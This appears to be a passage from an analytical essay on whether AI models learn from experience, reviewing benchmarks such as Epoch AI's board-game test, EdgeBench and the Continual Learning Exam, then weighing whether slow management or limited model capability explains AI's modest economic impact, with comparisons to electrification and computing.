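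The results are also getting old. The newest models in the paper, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, came out in the spring of 2026, and a test with newer models shows that a few months can make a big difference.

### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, has models repeatedly play a board game called Earthborne Rangers. The player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives, and the part of the game that Epoch uses has 21 of them. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it in training. It also consists almost entirely of cards, so a model's weakness with images should matter little.

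The first report, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), found that, as of July, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't improve over 30 playthroughs each. They could take notes, and they knew that only the last fifth of the playthroughs would count. Their scores stayed far below the 20 objectives of an experienced human player. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those of a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

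The models kept making the same basic mistake of taking too much damage. Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and so gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than 8 rounds. The models also tried few decks, although the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest.

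When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, they reached only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Poor note-taking was therefore only part of the problem, since the models also made limited use of someone else's good notes. Epoch later found that a guide with step-by-step instructions had a larger effect.

Epoch AI's *EBR-bench update* of 7 October 2026 reported a jump in scores. GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. This was legitimate, and the best human player in Epoch's study had done the same. Earlier models had played the card too, but none had worked out how much it could do. Epoch now bans the card because it lets players avoid most of the skills the test is meant to measure.

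A clever model might see the trick in its first game, so a perfect score doesn't show that practice helped. Epoch measures the effect of practice by comparing two kinds of run. In one, the model plays ten games and is scored on the better of the last two. In the other, it plays only two games and knows that both count. If practice helps, the score from the longer run should be higher.

In July, when Epoch AI launched the test, this difference was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from practice in one version of the experiment, and other leading models had gained 2 to 3, according to Epoch's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page. Epoch's Benjamin Ou then named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*.

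The comparison with people is rougher than the title suggests. Epoch can't make a person forget the game and start again with only two attempts, so it compares each person's first two playthroughs with their last two. The 13 people who finished the study knew that their early games wouldn't count. If they tried less hard in those games, Epoch has overstated how much people learn, and the gap in learning between people and models is even smaller.

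Epoch AI also found, in one set of experiments, that keeping more history helped one model and hurt another. It compared summarising at 250,000 tokens with waiting until the context window was nearly full. Summarising early lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 percentage points but raised GPT-5.5's by 13.3. An outside audit in July criticised the setup for getting less out of the models than it could. The auditors found contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes in the models' notes, and suggested forcing the models to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch refused, because it regards keeping good notes as part of what it is testing. It says that more capable models now take better notes.

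This matters for the disagreement between Patel and Nathan Lambert, who thought that the surrounding systems should solve continual learning. Epoch's basic setup, a folder of notes and automatic summaries, stayed much the same, but newer models got more out of it. Developers had evidently trained models that were better at learning without changing their weights during use. Amodei had predicted something like this when he said that training in varied environments would generalise. The developers may also have trained on similar games, in which case the improvement would be narrower than it looks.

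### Getting better at one long task

In the same month as Epoch's flat results, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reported that models were learning quickly. The models tested in ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which had both failed to improve at the board game.

EdgeBench has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Each takes human experts 57 hours on average. An agent can work on each task for at least 12 hours. It can test its work as it goes and submit versions to a hidden judge, which returns scores, verdicts or comments. The researchers analysed about 38,000 hours of such work.

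On average across all the tasks, an agent's best score so far followed this curve:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid / t)^β)

S(t) is the score after t hours, and Smax is the ceiling it approaches. The agent reaches half the ceiling at time tmid, and β sets how steep the curve is. With a ceiling of 60, a tmid of one hour and a β of 1, the score would be 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and about 55 after twelve. The actual averages for Opus 4.8 were similar, at 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve.

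The researchers also offer an explanation for this shape. If x is the share of the ceiling that the agent has reached, they assume that

dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

The equation includes the factor x because what the agent has already solved helps it with the rest, and the factor 1 − x because less and less remains to be solved. It uses the logarithm of time on the assumption that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching needed. Solving the equation gives the curve above.

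The curve fits the averages with an R² of 0.998, where 1 would be an exact fit. That is only weak support for the explanation, because other S-shaped curves fit nearly as well. Performance on single tasks doesn't follow the curve closely, because it has long plateaus, sudden jumps and occasional setbacks that the averaging smooths out.

A rising curve doesn't prove that the agents learned anything, because the best score so far can never fall and would rise even if an agent tried things at random. To test for learning, ByteDance Seed compared one continuous twelve-hour run of Opus 4.8 on each of 17 tasks with six separate two-hour attempts that each started from nothing. The continuous run reached 43.0, and the best of the separate attempts reached 36.1. Part of the 6.9-point difference must come from keeping half-finished work, which isn't the same as learning. But the comparison also leaves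 out whatever the agent learned within each two-hour attempt.

One claim is that models' learning speed doubles about every three months. It is based on 18 tasks on which all the models made similarly weak first attempts, and it measures how much they improved in the next two hours. That improvement grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, mainly because a larger share of the newer models' submissions contributed to it. Learning over months in an office may not follow the same trend, since these tests covered only two hours of work with a judge available.

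One of the case studies shows how much a judge's feedback can help. A GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the analysis from the first paper to report a detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions in twelve hours, more drafts of one report than most managers would mark in a day. Only 27 versions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, but the judge scored each part of the analysis separately, so the agent could tell which part was weakest and work on that. Its score rose from 42.8 to 67.0.

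Some newer models need much less experience than that. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar games function by playing them. This doesn't necessarily contradict Patel's estimate that people learn from far fewer examples than models do, because that estimate concerns training, which changes a model's weights. Astra worked the games out in its context window, and it may have been able to do so because it had been trained on a huge number of examples.

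### From one assignment to the next

Employees have to apply what they learn in one assignment to the next, which may be quite different. The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, comes closer to testing this. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, and each task consists of five linked assignments, called levels. In one task, a company uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first finds out which later bug fixes affect the company's chips. It then investigates one bug, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the result for security, and writes a notice for customers who bought the faulty chips. The agent keeps its memory through all 120 tasks, but its weights don't change.

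The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, completed 42.2 percent of the 600 levels with one attempt at each. In a second run, an agent that failed a level was told which broad category of requirements it had missed and could try once more. Opus 5 then completed 47.7 percent of the levels, including all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks. The median improvement across 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points.

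These low scores are weak evidence about whether the models learn. An agent passes a level only if it meets every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. A failure ends the task, and the remaining levels count as failed. Opus 5 reached the fifth level in only 40 tasks in the second run, and it passed it in 28 of those, or 70 percent. The 5.3 points also combine the effect of feedback with the effect of having another attempt. The CLE Team point out that measuring what agents carry over from task to task would require a further experiment that clears the harness's memory before each task.

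The same models also did much better in some harnesses than in others. With feedback, six models completed 28 percent of the levels on average in a harness called Hermes-Agent and 17 percent in one called OpenClaw. A firm whose model doesn't learn may therefore have chosen the wrong software to run it, which fits Lambert's view.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, November 2026) compared how five agents performed when they kept their conversation and files from earlier problems and when they started each problem without them. The agents worked through series of three to five related problems, such as forecasting traffic or electricity use, with half an hour for each problem.

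All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their history. On a 100-point scale that combines quality and speed, the average gains ranged from 3.0 points for GPT-5.4 to 21.3 for Kimi K3. The quality of the final solutions hardly changed, except for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gained 7.6 points. The other four agents ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of no more than half a point. A quarter of the way through the half hour, agents with a history led by 24 points on average, but by the end they led by only 1.2.

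Agents with a history led because they produced a working solution earlier, and in some cases their first solution was also better. When Qin and colleagues corrected for both, no agent had any advantage left. There was no general sign that experience made the agents better at improving a solution they already had.

The researchers also tested whether the content of the memories mattered. On one series of forecasting problems, agents received cards with lessons from earlier problems in the series, cards from an unrelated series, or no cards. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as the relevant ones. In some other runs, memory made results worse. One detailed set of cards led Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of model, and other agents applied an old lesson too rigidly.

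An employer would still value the head start, because reaching the same result in less time costs less. But Patel valued the improvement in the video editors' results, and agents in this experiment rarely improved in that way. However, the experiment was small, the problems were short, and most comparisons used a single pair of runs. The strongest agents also had less room to improve, because they did well without any history.

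### Which kind of learning Patel's argument needs

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 learned quickly in EdgeBench and not at all from the board game because the two tests ask for different things. An EdgeBench agent keeps working on the same piece of work, so every improvement stays in place while it tries the next. Each playthrough of the board game starts from the beginning, and the agent has only its notes and summaries to help it do better. It also has to discover for itself which achievements count. Ordinary jobs are harder to learn from in most of these respects:

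| | What stays the same | Feedback | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EdgeBench* | The task and the work so far | Scores, verdicts or comments on every submission | 12 hours, sometimes up to 72 |
| Epoch AI's board game | The game and its rules | Events in the game | 10 playthroughs |
| *Continual Learning Bench* | The setting, with some changes | Error messages and results | 12 to 120 short tasks |
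| *Continual AutoResearch* | The type of problem | Results on practice data | 3 to 5 half-hour problems |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | The role, for five assignments | Pass or fail, and sometimes a hint | 120 tasks |
| Editing a podcast | The host and the audience | Occasional remarks, audience figures | Months or years |

An editor can't tell from a remark such as "this drags in the middle" how much to cut, or whether the next interview will have the same fault. The audience's reaction arrives late and depends on the guest as well as the editing. A model could be excellent at raising its score on a fixed task and still learn little from a year of such feedback. Patel's argument requires only that models be weak at learning from this kind of feedback. EdgeBench and ARC-AGI-3 therefore don't refute it, although they do refute the claim that models can't learn from experience at all.

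The board game is a more serious problem for Patel's argument, because the newest models get better at it through practice, with no judge to mark their attempts. The result also bears on Patel's conclusion that lasting learning has to go into the weights. Epoch's standard setting summarises a model's history whenever it reaches 250,000 tokens, so most of what a model learns there has to be kept in notes and summaries. That works for ten rounds of a game with fixed rules, but a job produces far more material and changes over time, and it is harder to know in advance what will be worth keeping.

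Continual Learning Bench and Continual AutoResearch are closer to what Patel has in mind, because they test whether lessons carry over to different problems. Their results support Patel's view. In one, the best system captured about a quarter of the possible gain, and in the other, most agents did no better than if they had remembered nothing. But neither test included the models that later improved at the board game. An up-to-date test would have to give those models months of varied work in a single office, with only the occasional feedback a new employee would get. It would also have to compare them with that employee and with copies of the models whose notes had been erased.

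## The argument that managers are what holds AI back

People who blame managers don't have to claim that a model would learn much from a year in an office. They think companies have barely used what models can do on the first day. In his reply to Patel, David Shapiro wrote that the limit is no longer "the intelligence of the model" and has become "the inertia of the enterprise". He compared AI to a powerful jet engine for which nobody has built the airframe. Set out in steps, the argument is:

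1. Released models can already do a great deal of valuable work.
2. Companies that redesign their work around models gain much more than companies that merely hand them out.
3. Most companies have not redesigned their work.
4. They could do so profitably today, but habit, caution or a lack of ideas stops them.
5. So management, rather than the technology, limits what AI does for the economy.

The conclusion depends on the fourth claim, which people who make this argument often skip. It matters because a company that would lose money by reorganising now is not badly managed if it leaves things as they are.

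### The capability overhang

AI companies make a similar argument when they talk, like Mollick, about a capability overhang. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) called on the world to keep track of the overhang. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote that the idea kept coming up at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, blamed workers more than managers. In Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), he complained that employees give models tasks that are too small, such as web searches, or too big, such as solving billion-dollar problems. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already made a similar argument, according to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*.

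These companies sell AI, so it suits them if customers blame themselves for poor results. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the OpenAI programme that offers AI to governments, warned in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that countries slow to use AI could fall behind in ways that are hard to reverse. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* called the company's warning advertising and suggested that AI may not yet be ready for use everywhere. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), thought that talk of a gap let OpenAI avoid admitting that it had no clear product-market fit, meaning a product that meets an evident demand.

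Consultants and recruiters also stand to gain from this argument. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) quotes Rob Hornby, who jointly runs the consulting firm AlixPartners, as saying that almost every company in the world needs a substantive transformation, which he called "a massive creator of demand". The head of an executive recruiting firm told Peck that some companies were replacing 20 to 30 percent of their leadership teams because those executives couldn't adapt to AI.

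Peck also cites Anthropic's filing to go public, which names "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to the company's growth. The filing deserves more weight than a blog post because the law punishes companies that mislead investors. But such filings list every obstacle the lawyers can think of, so including this resistance doesn't mean that it matters more than the flaws in the models.

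OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure the overhang. It compares how many reasoning tokens, the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers, were used by people on the same $20-a-month plan, ChatGPT Plus. Users at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. OpenAI's own employees averaged fifteen times as many as the typical subscriber. Even among active users of the version for large companies, 19 percent had never tried data analysis and 14 percent had never used a reasoning model.

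These figures measure how much reasoning the model does, not how much its users gain. Someone planning a dinner needs fewer reasoning tokens than someone checking a proof, and would get little from using more. Heavy users would use more tokens than typical users even if everyone used the product perfectly. OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy, but adds that in a survey of 9,000 workers, those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work suits the models would probably use more features and save more time.

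The more serious problem for the argument about managers is that people generally buy ChatGPT Plus for themselves, so no manager decides how they use it. If they miss most of its value, either they too lack ideas for using it, or they have less use for the models than OpenAI thinks.

### Why the first electric motors changed so little

Economic history better supports the claim that redesign matters. In the late 1980s, computers had spread through offices but productivity was growing slowly. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David tried to explain this by comparing the computer with the dynamo, or electric generator.

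In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. *The Diffusion Dilemma* (Arena Magazine, 2025) describes how, when electricity came, managers at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The machines still had to run at the pace of the shafts, so the motor brought little benefit.

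David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain what came next. Many factories adopted group drive, in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. In the 1920s, firms building new plants could switch to unit drive, which gives machines their own motors. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, so they could be lighter and have a single storey. Firms could arrange the machines so that materials moved quickly from one to the next, and could rearrange one department without shutting down the whole plant.

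The productivity gains from electricity came decades after Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s. According to *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000), electricity supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904, and did not pass 50 percent until around 1920. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1 percent a year for three decades, but grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

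An insurance company that gives every claims handler a chatbot but keeps its old forms, departments and approvals is like the factory with a motor on the old shaft. Brian Elliott, who works for a workplace consulting firm, told Peck that individuals at almost every company have reported gains that don't show up in the company's overall results. In software, he said, AI has sped up writing code but not working out what to do with it.

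David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants", rather than blaming the factory owners. An owner had already paid for the old factory, so a new one had to save enough to cover its whole price. Electricity from regional utilities also did not become much cheaper until about 1914 to 1917. After mass immigration from Europe ended, the hourly pay of industrial workers in the 1920s was 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier, and employers began to hire more selectively and keep workers longer. David and Wright think these changes contributed to the surge in productivity alongside electrification.

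Expertise was scarce as well. Pethokoukis (2023), in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, quotes a 1990 article in which David explained that the principle of the new factory was clear long before it was widely used. People had to work out the details for many kinds of plant in many places, which trained the architects and engineers that later factories needed. An owner who waited for those experts was not necessarily slow to understand the new design.

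### How a good investment can look like a failure

Reorganisation also distorts the statistics that people use to judge it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that a technology like electricity or computing requires a lot of investment in intangible assets, such as new procedures and trained staff. National accounts include the cost of this work but often leave out what it creates. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, when the unrecorded assets raise output. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

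In this example, again with invented numbers, the insurance company has 100 employees who each settle 10 claims a day. In the second and third years, ten of them redesign the work instead of settling claims. After each year of redesign, everyone who handles claims can settle one more a day. The last column of the table values the redesign at the number of claims those ten people would otherwise have settled.

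| Year | Settling claims | Redesigning | Claims settled a day | Claims plus redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 people | 0 people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 90 people | 10 people | 900 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 90 people | 10 people | 990 | 1,100 |
| 4 | 100 people | 0 people | 1,200 | 1,200 |

A statistician who counts only claims as output would see productivity fall by 10 percent in the second year, then rise by 10 percent in the third and 21 percent in the fourth. If the statistician also counts the redesign, output stays level in the second year, then grows by 10 percent in the third and 9 percent in the fourth. A complete correction would also treat the new procedures as capital, like a machine, and credit the later gains to them.

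In the second year, this company looks worse than a competitor that has done nothing, so a manager with annual targets has a reason not to start, which supports the argument about inertia. But the company would also have reported 900 claims that year if the ten people had produced nothing useful. The J-curve shows that large gains can follow poor early results, but it doesn't show that they will. Peck reports that Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has found no financial payoff from AI outside the technology sector so far. The J-curve can explain that finding, but so can the possibility that AI doesn't work well enough.

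Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the hidden investment in computer hardware and software would raise the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent. They infer the size of that investment from stock-market valuations, as Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn't Technology Sped Up Productivity?* explains. Using this method for AI today would be risky, because it would overstate a company's hidden investment if investors are too optimistic about its AI plans.

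### Badly managed companies

Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen have produced some of the best evidence that many companies leave easy profits untouched for years, even though an economist might expect better-run competitors to take their customers. For *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), their interviewers questioned managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They scored each firm on 18 practices, including how it tracked production, set targets and dealt with poor performance. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Very badly managed firms were more common where competition was weak and where families passed control to the eldest son.

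Those are correlations, but Bloom and other colleagues later ran an experiment at textile plants in India, giving randomly chosen plants free help from management consultants. *Does Management Matter?* (2013) reported that better practices raised productivity by 17 percent in the first year. The researchers concluded that the firms had not adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Some owners had never heard of the practices, and others didn't believe they would be profitable. This is good evidence that a lack of ideas can keep a business from making profitable changes.

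A third study, *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), by Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and Van Reenen, is more relevant to the dispute about AI. It found that American multinationals in Britain got more productivity out of computers than other multinationals there. British workplaces also began to get more out of their computers after American firms took them over. Bloom and colleagues traced much of the difference to how American firms managed people, for example in promotions and rewards.

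At least for computers, this supports the second step of the argument, that companies can get very different results from the same technology. It doesn't show that management was the only limit, because the well-managed American companies might have gained even more from better computers.

### Three reasons for delay

Some of the obstacles that Shapiro calls inertia have little to do with stodginess, such as access controls, security audits, legal liability and rules about where data may be stored. He notes that an agent with the wrong permissions could read every email on a company's server. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck describes banks that fear having to pay when an agent spends a customer's money against the customer's wishes. Hornby told Peck that anyone who fears being liable is "just stopping the activity".

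The banks' fear partly reflects how reliable they think the models are. An agent that never made an unwanted purchase would need fewer safeguards, so a better model would remove some of what Shapiro counts as enterprise inertia. Other obstacles on his list would remain even with a perfect model, because a company would still have to decide which data the model may access.

Delay can have three causes, and only one of them justifies calling managers stodgy. That cause is habit or a lack of ideas: a change would be profitable today, even after all its costs, but the manager doesn't see this or doesn't make the effort. It was the main problem in the Indian textile plants, and it seems to affect some AI spending too. Peck describes a dinner for personnel executives where one guest had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of the value it had created. Complacency may add to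 the problem. Messer (2026), in *Collective[i] cofounder*, says that 76 percent of executives believe their companies are leaders in AI when only 10 percent are. Stephen Messer co-founded an AI company, so he too gains if executives feel behind.

Adjustment costs can also make delay the right choice. They include the wages of people who redesign the work, the mistakes made while everyone learns the new procedures, and the loss of equipment or software that still works. The factory owners who kept their shafts faced these kinds of costs.

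Finally, a manager who seems slow may be sensibly waiting for a better model. Suppose that reorganising an office around today's model costs $1 million and saves $100,000 a month. A new model arriving in eight months could save $200,000 a month, but would require another $1 million reorganisation. Over two years, the company would gain $1.4 million if it reorganised now and kept the old model, $2 million if it reorganised both times, and $2.2 million if it waited and reorganised once.

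Waiting is no longer the best choice if enough of the first reorganisation can be reused. If half of it can, the second costs only $500,000, and the company that reorganises twice gains $2.5 million. For a company that will adopt the next model in any case, it pays to start now if

sT > (1 − c)R

where s is the monthly saving from today's model, T is the number of months until the next one, R is the cost of reorganising and c is the share of that work that carries over. In the example, the savings before the new model arrives come to $800,000, so starting now pays if more than a fifth of the work carries over.

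*Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much work companies have to redo when they replace a model. In an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47 percent said that their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year and kept the rest of the application. Of these, 70 percent said that the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36 percent said more than a month. Only 13 percent found it almost effortless. A new leading model appears every few months, so a company that wants to keep up has to do this work repeatedly.

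Still, reorganising a company takes far more than a few weeks of engineering. Much of the original work evidently carries over, which weakens the case for waiting. But the survey may make switching look easier than it is, because companies that expected it to be very hard probably didn't try.

Waiting may also explain why tractors spread slowly on American farms. Arena Magazine cites the fact that only 4 percent of farms had one by 1920, almost thirty years after the machine appeared, as evidence that even a profitable technology can take decades to spread. But in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri found that farmers adopted tractors between 1910 and 1960 at about the pace one would expect if they were calculating sensibly. Tractors kept getting better, and horses remained competitive until farm labour became more expensive.

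The three causes look the same from outside, because in each case the company hasn't changed. One way to tell them apart is to show its managers a similar company that has reorganised and profited. Managers who lacked the idea should then act, as the Indian firms did once consultants had shown them what to do. Managers with high adjustment costs, or with good reason to expect a much better model soon, would still not reorganise.

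### Slow diffusion without slow managers

Some people expect AI to spread slowly but don't blame managers much for it. The economist Tyler Cowen told Patel at a conference in 2024 that AI would raise economic growth by about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, after 30 to 40 years the economy would be about 16 to 22 percent larger than it would have been without AI. Cowen thinks this would transform the world, but people would hardly notice it in any single year.

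Cowen argues that AI will leave large parts of the economy behind for a long time. He guesses that government, healthcare, education and nonprofit organisations make up half of the American economy, though these categories overlap. If these organisations fail to use AI well, they won't disappear at once, as a business in a competitive market might. He expects that replacing them will take about 30 years.

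Cowen also expects intelligence to become less valuable as it becomes plentiful, because other things will then limit output. AI might halve the 20 years it takes to develop a drug, but the drug would still have to go through clinical trials. New data centres need electricity, and new power stations take years to build. Most of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, he noted, even though the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce.

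When Cowen called people the bottleneck, he meant more than managers. He invited Patel to sit with a university committee planning how to use AI in the curriculum, but he was also thinking of citizens who will oppose AI because they raised their children for a different kind of world. Even perfect managers could not remove that opposition or abolish clinical trials.

Half a percentage point is a very low estimate, and slow sectors alone can't explain it. If half of the economy gained nothing, the other half would have to grow only about one point faster to raise overall growth by half a point. Patel objected that China had grown by 10 percent a year for decades. Cowen replied that China had started out extremely poor and had a lot of catching up to do. His forecast relies heavily on a general rule that people who study the spread of technology never expect it to be fast. He was talking about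 AI that would be both smart and conscientious, so he expected a delay even if the models became much better than those of 2024.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the adoption of those products by individuals, and the slower diffusion of AI as organisations and laws adapt. Rapid progress at one stage doesn't remove the delays at the others. They expect large economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity.

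Narayanan and Kapoor also think that caution is often right where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in hospital patients. The tool did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. A hospital that insisted on a long trial first would have adopted the tool slowly, and its patients would have been better off.

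### Whether the models are good enough

The sepsis tool points to a weakness in the comparison with electricity. An electric motor in an old factory turned the shaft as promised. The factory's layout limited what the owner gained from it, but nobody had to check the motor's work. People often have to check a language model's output, and the cost of checking can use up the savings.

To support the claim that models can already do valuable work, OpenAI cites GDPval, its own test of 1,320 specialised tasks from 44 occupations. Its paper *Ending the Capability Overhang* reports that GPT-5.2 completed about 70 percent of them to the standard of industry experts. That is a strong result, and newer models are more capable. But office work usually consists of several tasks in a row. If each of five tasks has a 70 percent chance of meeting the standard, and success on one doesn't affect the others,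 all five will meet it only 17 percent of the time. At 95 percent per task, the figure is 77 percent.

The calculation is a little too pessimistic, since a result below an expert's standard may still be usable and an employee can correct one task before the next begins. But the employee then has to check every stage. A better model would reduce this work without any change in management, so at least part of the delay comes from the technology.

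Office computers are a closer parallel to AI than electric motors, because they often disappointed people after they were installed. David wrote in 2000 that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times as much as buying it. Writing a letter on one also involved company style sheets, file servers, backups and troubleshooting. New programs made documents look better but did little to change how people worked together.

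David partly blamed the design of the computers. In the 1980s, general-purpose machines displaced simpler ones that did a single job, such as word processing, and the industry kept adding features that most users didn't need. Businesses had to adapt these machines to their tasks at great expense. A language model in a chat window is even more general, so people may mistake a shortage of tools built for particular kinds of work, like Claude Code, for poor management.

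David also warned against using the dynamo as a forecast. The history of electricity showed that it was too early to give up on computers, but he thought nothing guaranteed a surge in productivity.

AI's effect on software development is evidence against putting most of the blame on managers. Peck, who describes companies outside the technology sector as pulling back from AI, also writes that there is little question it has changed how software engineers work. Many large companies employ both programmers and claims handlers, under the same senior executives and lawyers. If the habits of those executives and lawyers were the main obstacle, AI should have stalled in both departments. The difference between the departments is easier to explain by how well the models suit the work than by how stodgy the managers are, although programmers may also be keener on new tools, and their work is easier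 to reorganise because it is already digital.

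## Would a fully capable AI worker be adopted quickly?

In December 2025, Patel argued against people who blame slow diffusion for AI's limited effect on the economy, saying that if models could do what employees do, companies could put them to work like new employees without having to rebuild themselves around AI. The difference is like that between reorganising a factory around electric motors, which may take decades, and hiring an electrician, which can take a few weeks.

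The comparison comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Patel quotes in the December essay. Byrnes asked how "highly-skilled, experienced, and entrepreneurial immigrant humans" manage to join an economy immediately, and noted that human-level AI could do the same.

In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) defined AGI as a system that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills, and stressed that it didn't exist yet. *Foom & Doom 1*, another of his 2025 essays, described three views of how AI will come to do a new kind of work, such as industrial design. Economists expect people to do a lot of research and development to fit AI to the task. Many AI researchers expect other AIs to do that research and development eventually. Byrnes thinks neither people nor AIs will have to do it. He points out that there are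 8 billion copies of roughly one human brain design, and that a copy that wants to do industrial design can just figure it out. He expects a future AI to do the same, but thinks it will need a different learning algorithm from the one language models use.

Patel argues that a fully capable AI worker would be even easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's internal messages and shared files in minutes, and pick up whatever the company's other AI workers had learned. Hiring people is also what economists call a lemons market, because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones. But once a company had found a good AI worker, it could start more copies of it.

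The argument runs as follows:

1. Companies quickly hire people who can do the work.
2. An AI that could do the work as well as a person would be at least as easy to take on.
3. Companies have been slow to take on AI, except for coding.
4. So AI can't yet do the work as well as a person.

Patel therefore calls the appeal to diffusion "cope for missing capabilities". His conclusion follows if his premises are true, but few people in this dispute would deny it. Amodei told Patel, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." Mollick claims that companies could gain far more from models that people guide and check. Patel's argument doesn't rebut that claim, because it only works against the view that models are already complete workers.

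It also doesn't show which capability is missing. In the 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that unreliable computer use was one obstacle to deployment. Scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in a year and a quarter. An agent that can't reliably operate a computer can't edit videos, however well it learns. Patel replied that models also fell short on text-only tasks, where computer use can't be the explanation.

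Whether AI has spread slowly depends on what it is compared with. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of research on AI forecasts, reports the view that AI has been adopted far faster than earlier general-purpose technologies. AI adoption looks slow compared with hiring, the comparison Patel favors, but that comparison assumes skill is all a worker needs.

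### What a worker needs besides skill

Skilled immigrants often can't join an economy immediately. *Aligning High-Skilled Immigration Policy with National Strategy* (Neufeld, 2025) reports that American employers register for more than three times as many H-1B visas, which let skilled foreigners work temporarily, as are available each year. The government allocates the visas at random. Judging foreign engineers by how many work in America would therefore badly underrate them. But the same figures support Patel's view of employers, who are competing for these people while the law keeps most of them out.

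The law could also slow the adoption of a capable AI. A model might have more medical knowledge than any doctor, but it has no medical licence and an injured patient can't sue it, so someone else has to answer for its mistakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats this as a limit on AI's economic effect, because experienced people have to check what AI does and accept responsibility for the result. If companies use AI instead of hiring beginners, fewer people will gain that experience.

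The need to control an AI's access to company files would also slow adoption. Patel sees an advantage in an AI's ability to read all of a company's files in minutes, but few companies would give a new employee access to all of them. An employee who leaks files can lose their career or go to prison. These penalties can't be applied to an AI, so the company must rely on technical controls, which take time to set up.

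References may be easier for an AI worker to get. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) notes that agents can finish some tasks much faster than people, so employers learn sooner how well they perform. An agent could build up the equivalent of several years' references in a few weeks, but its successor might behave differently and need new references.

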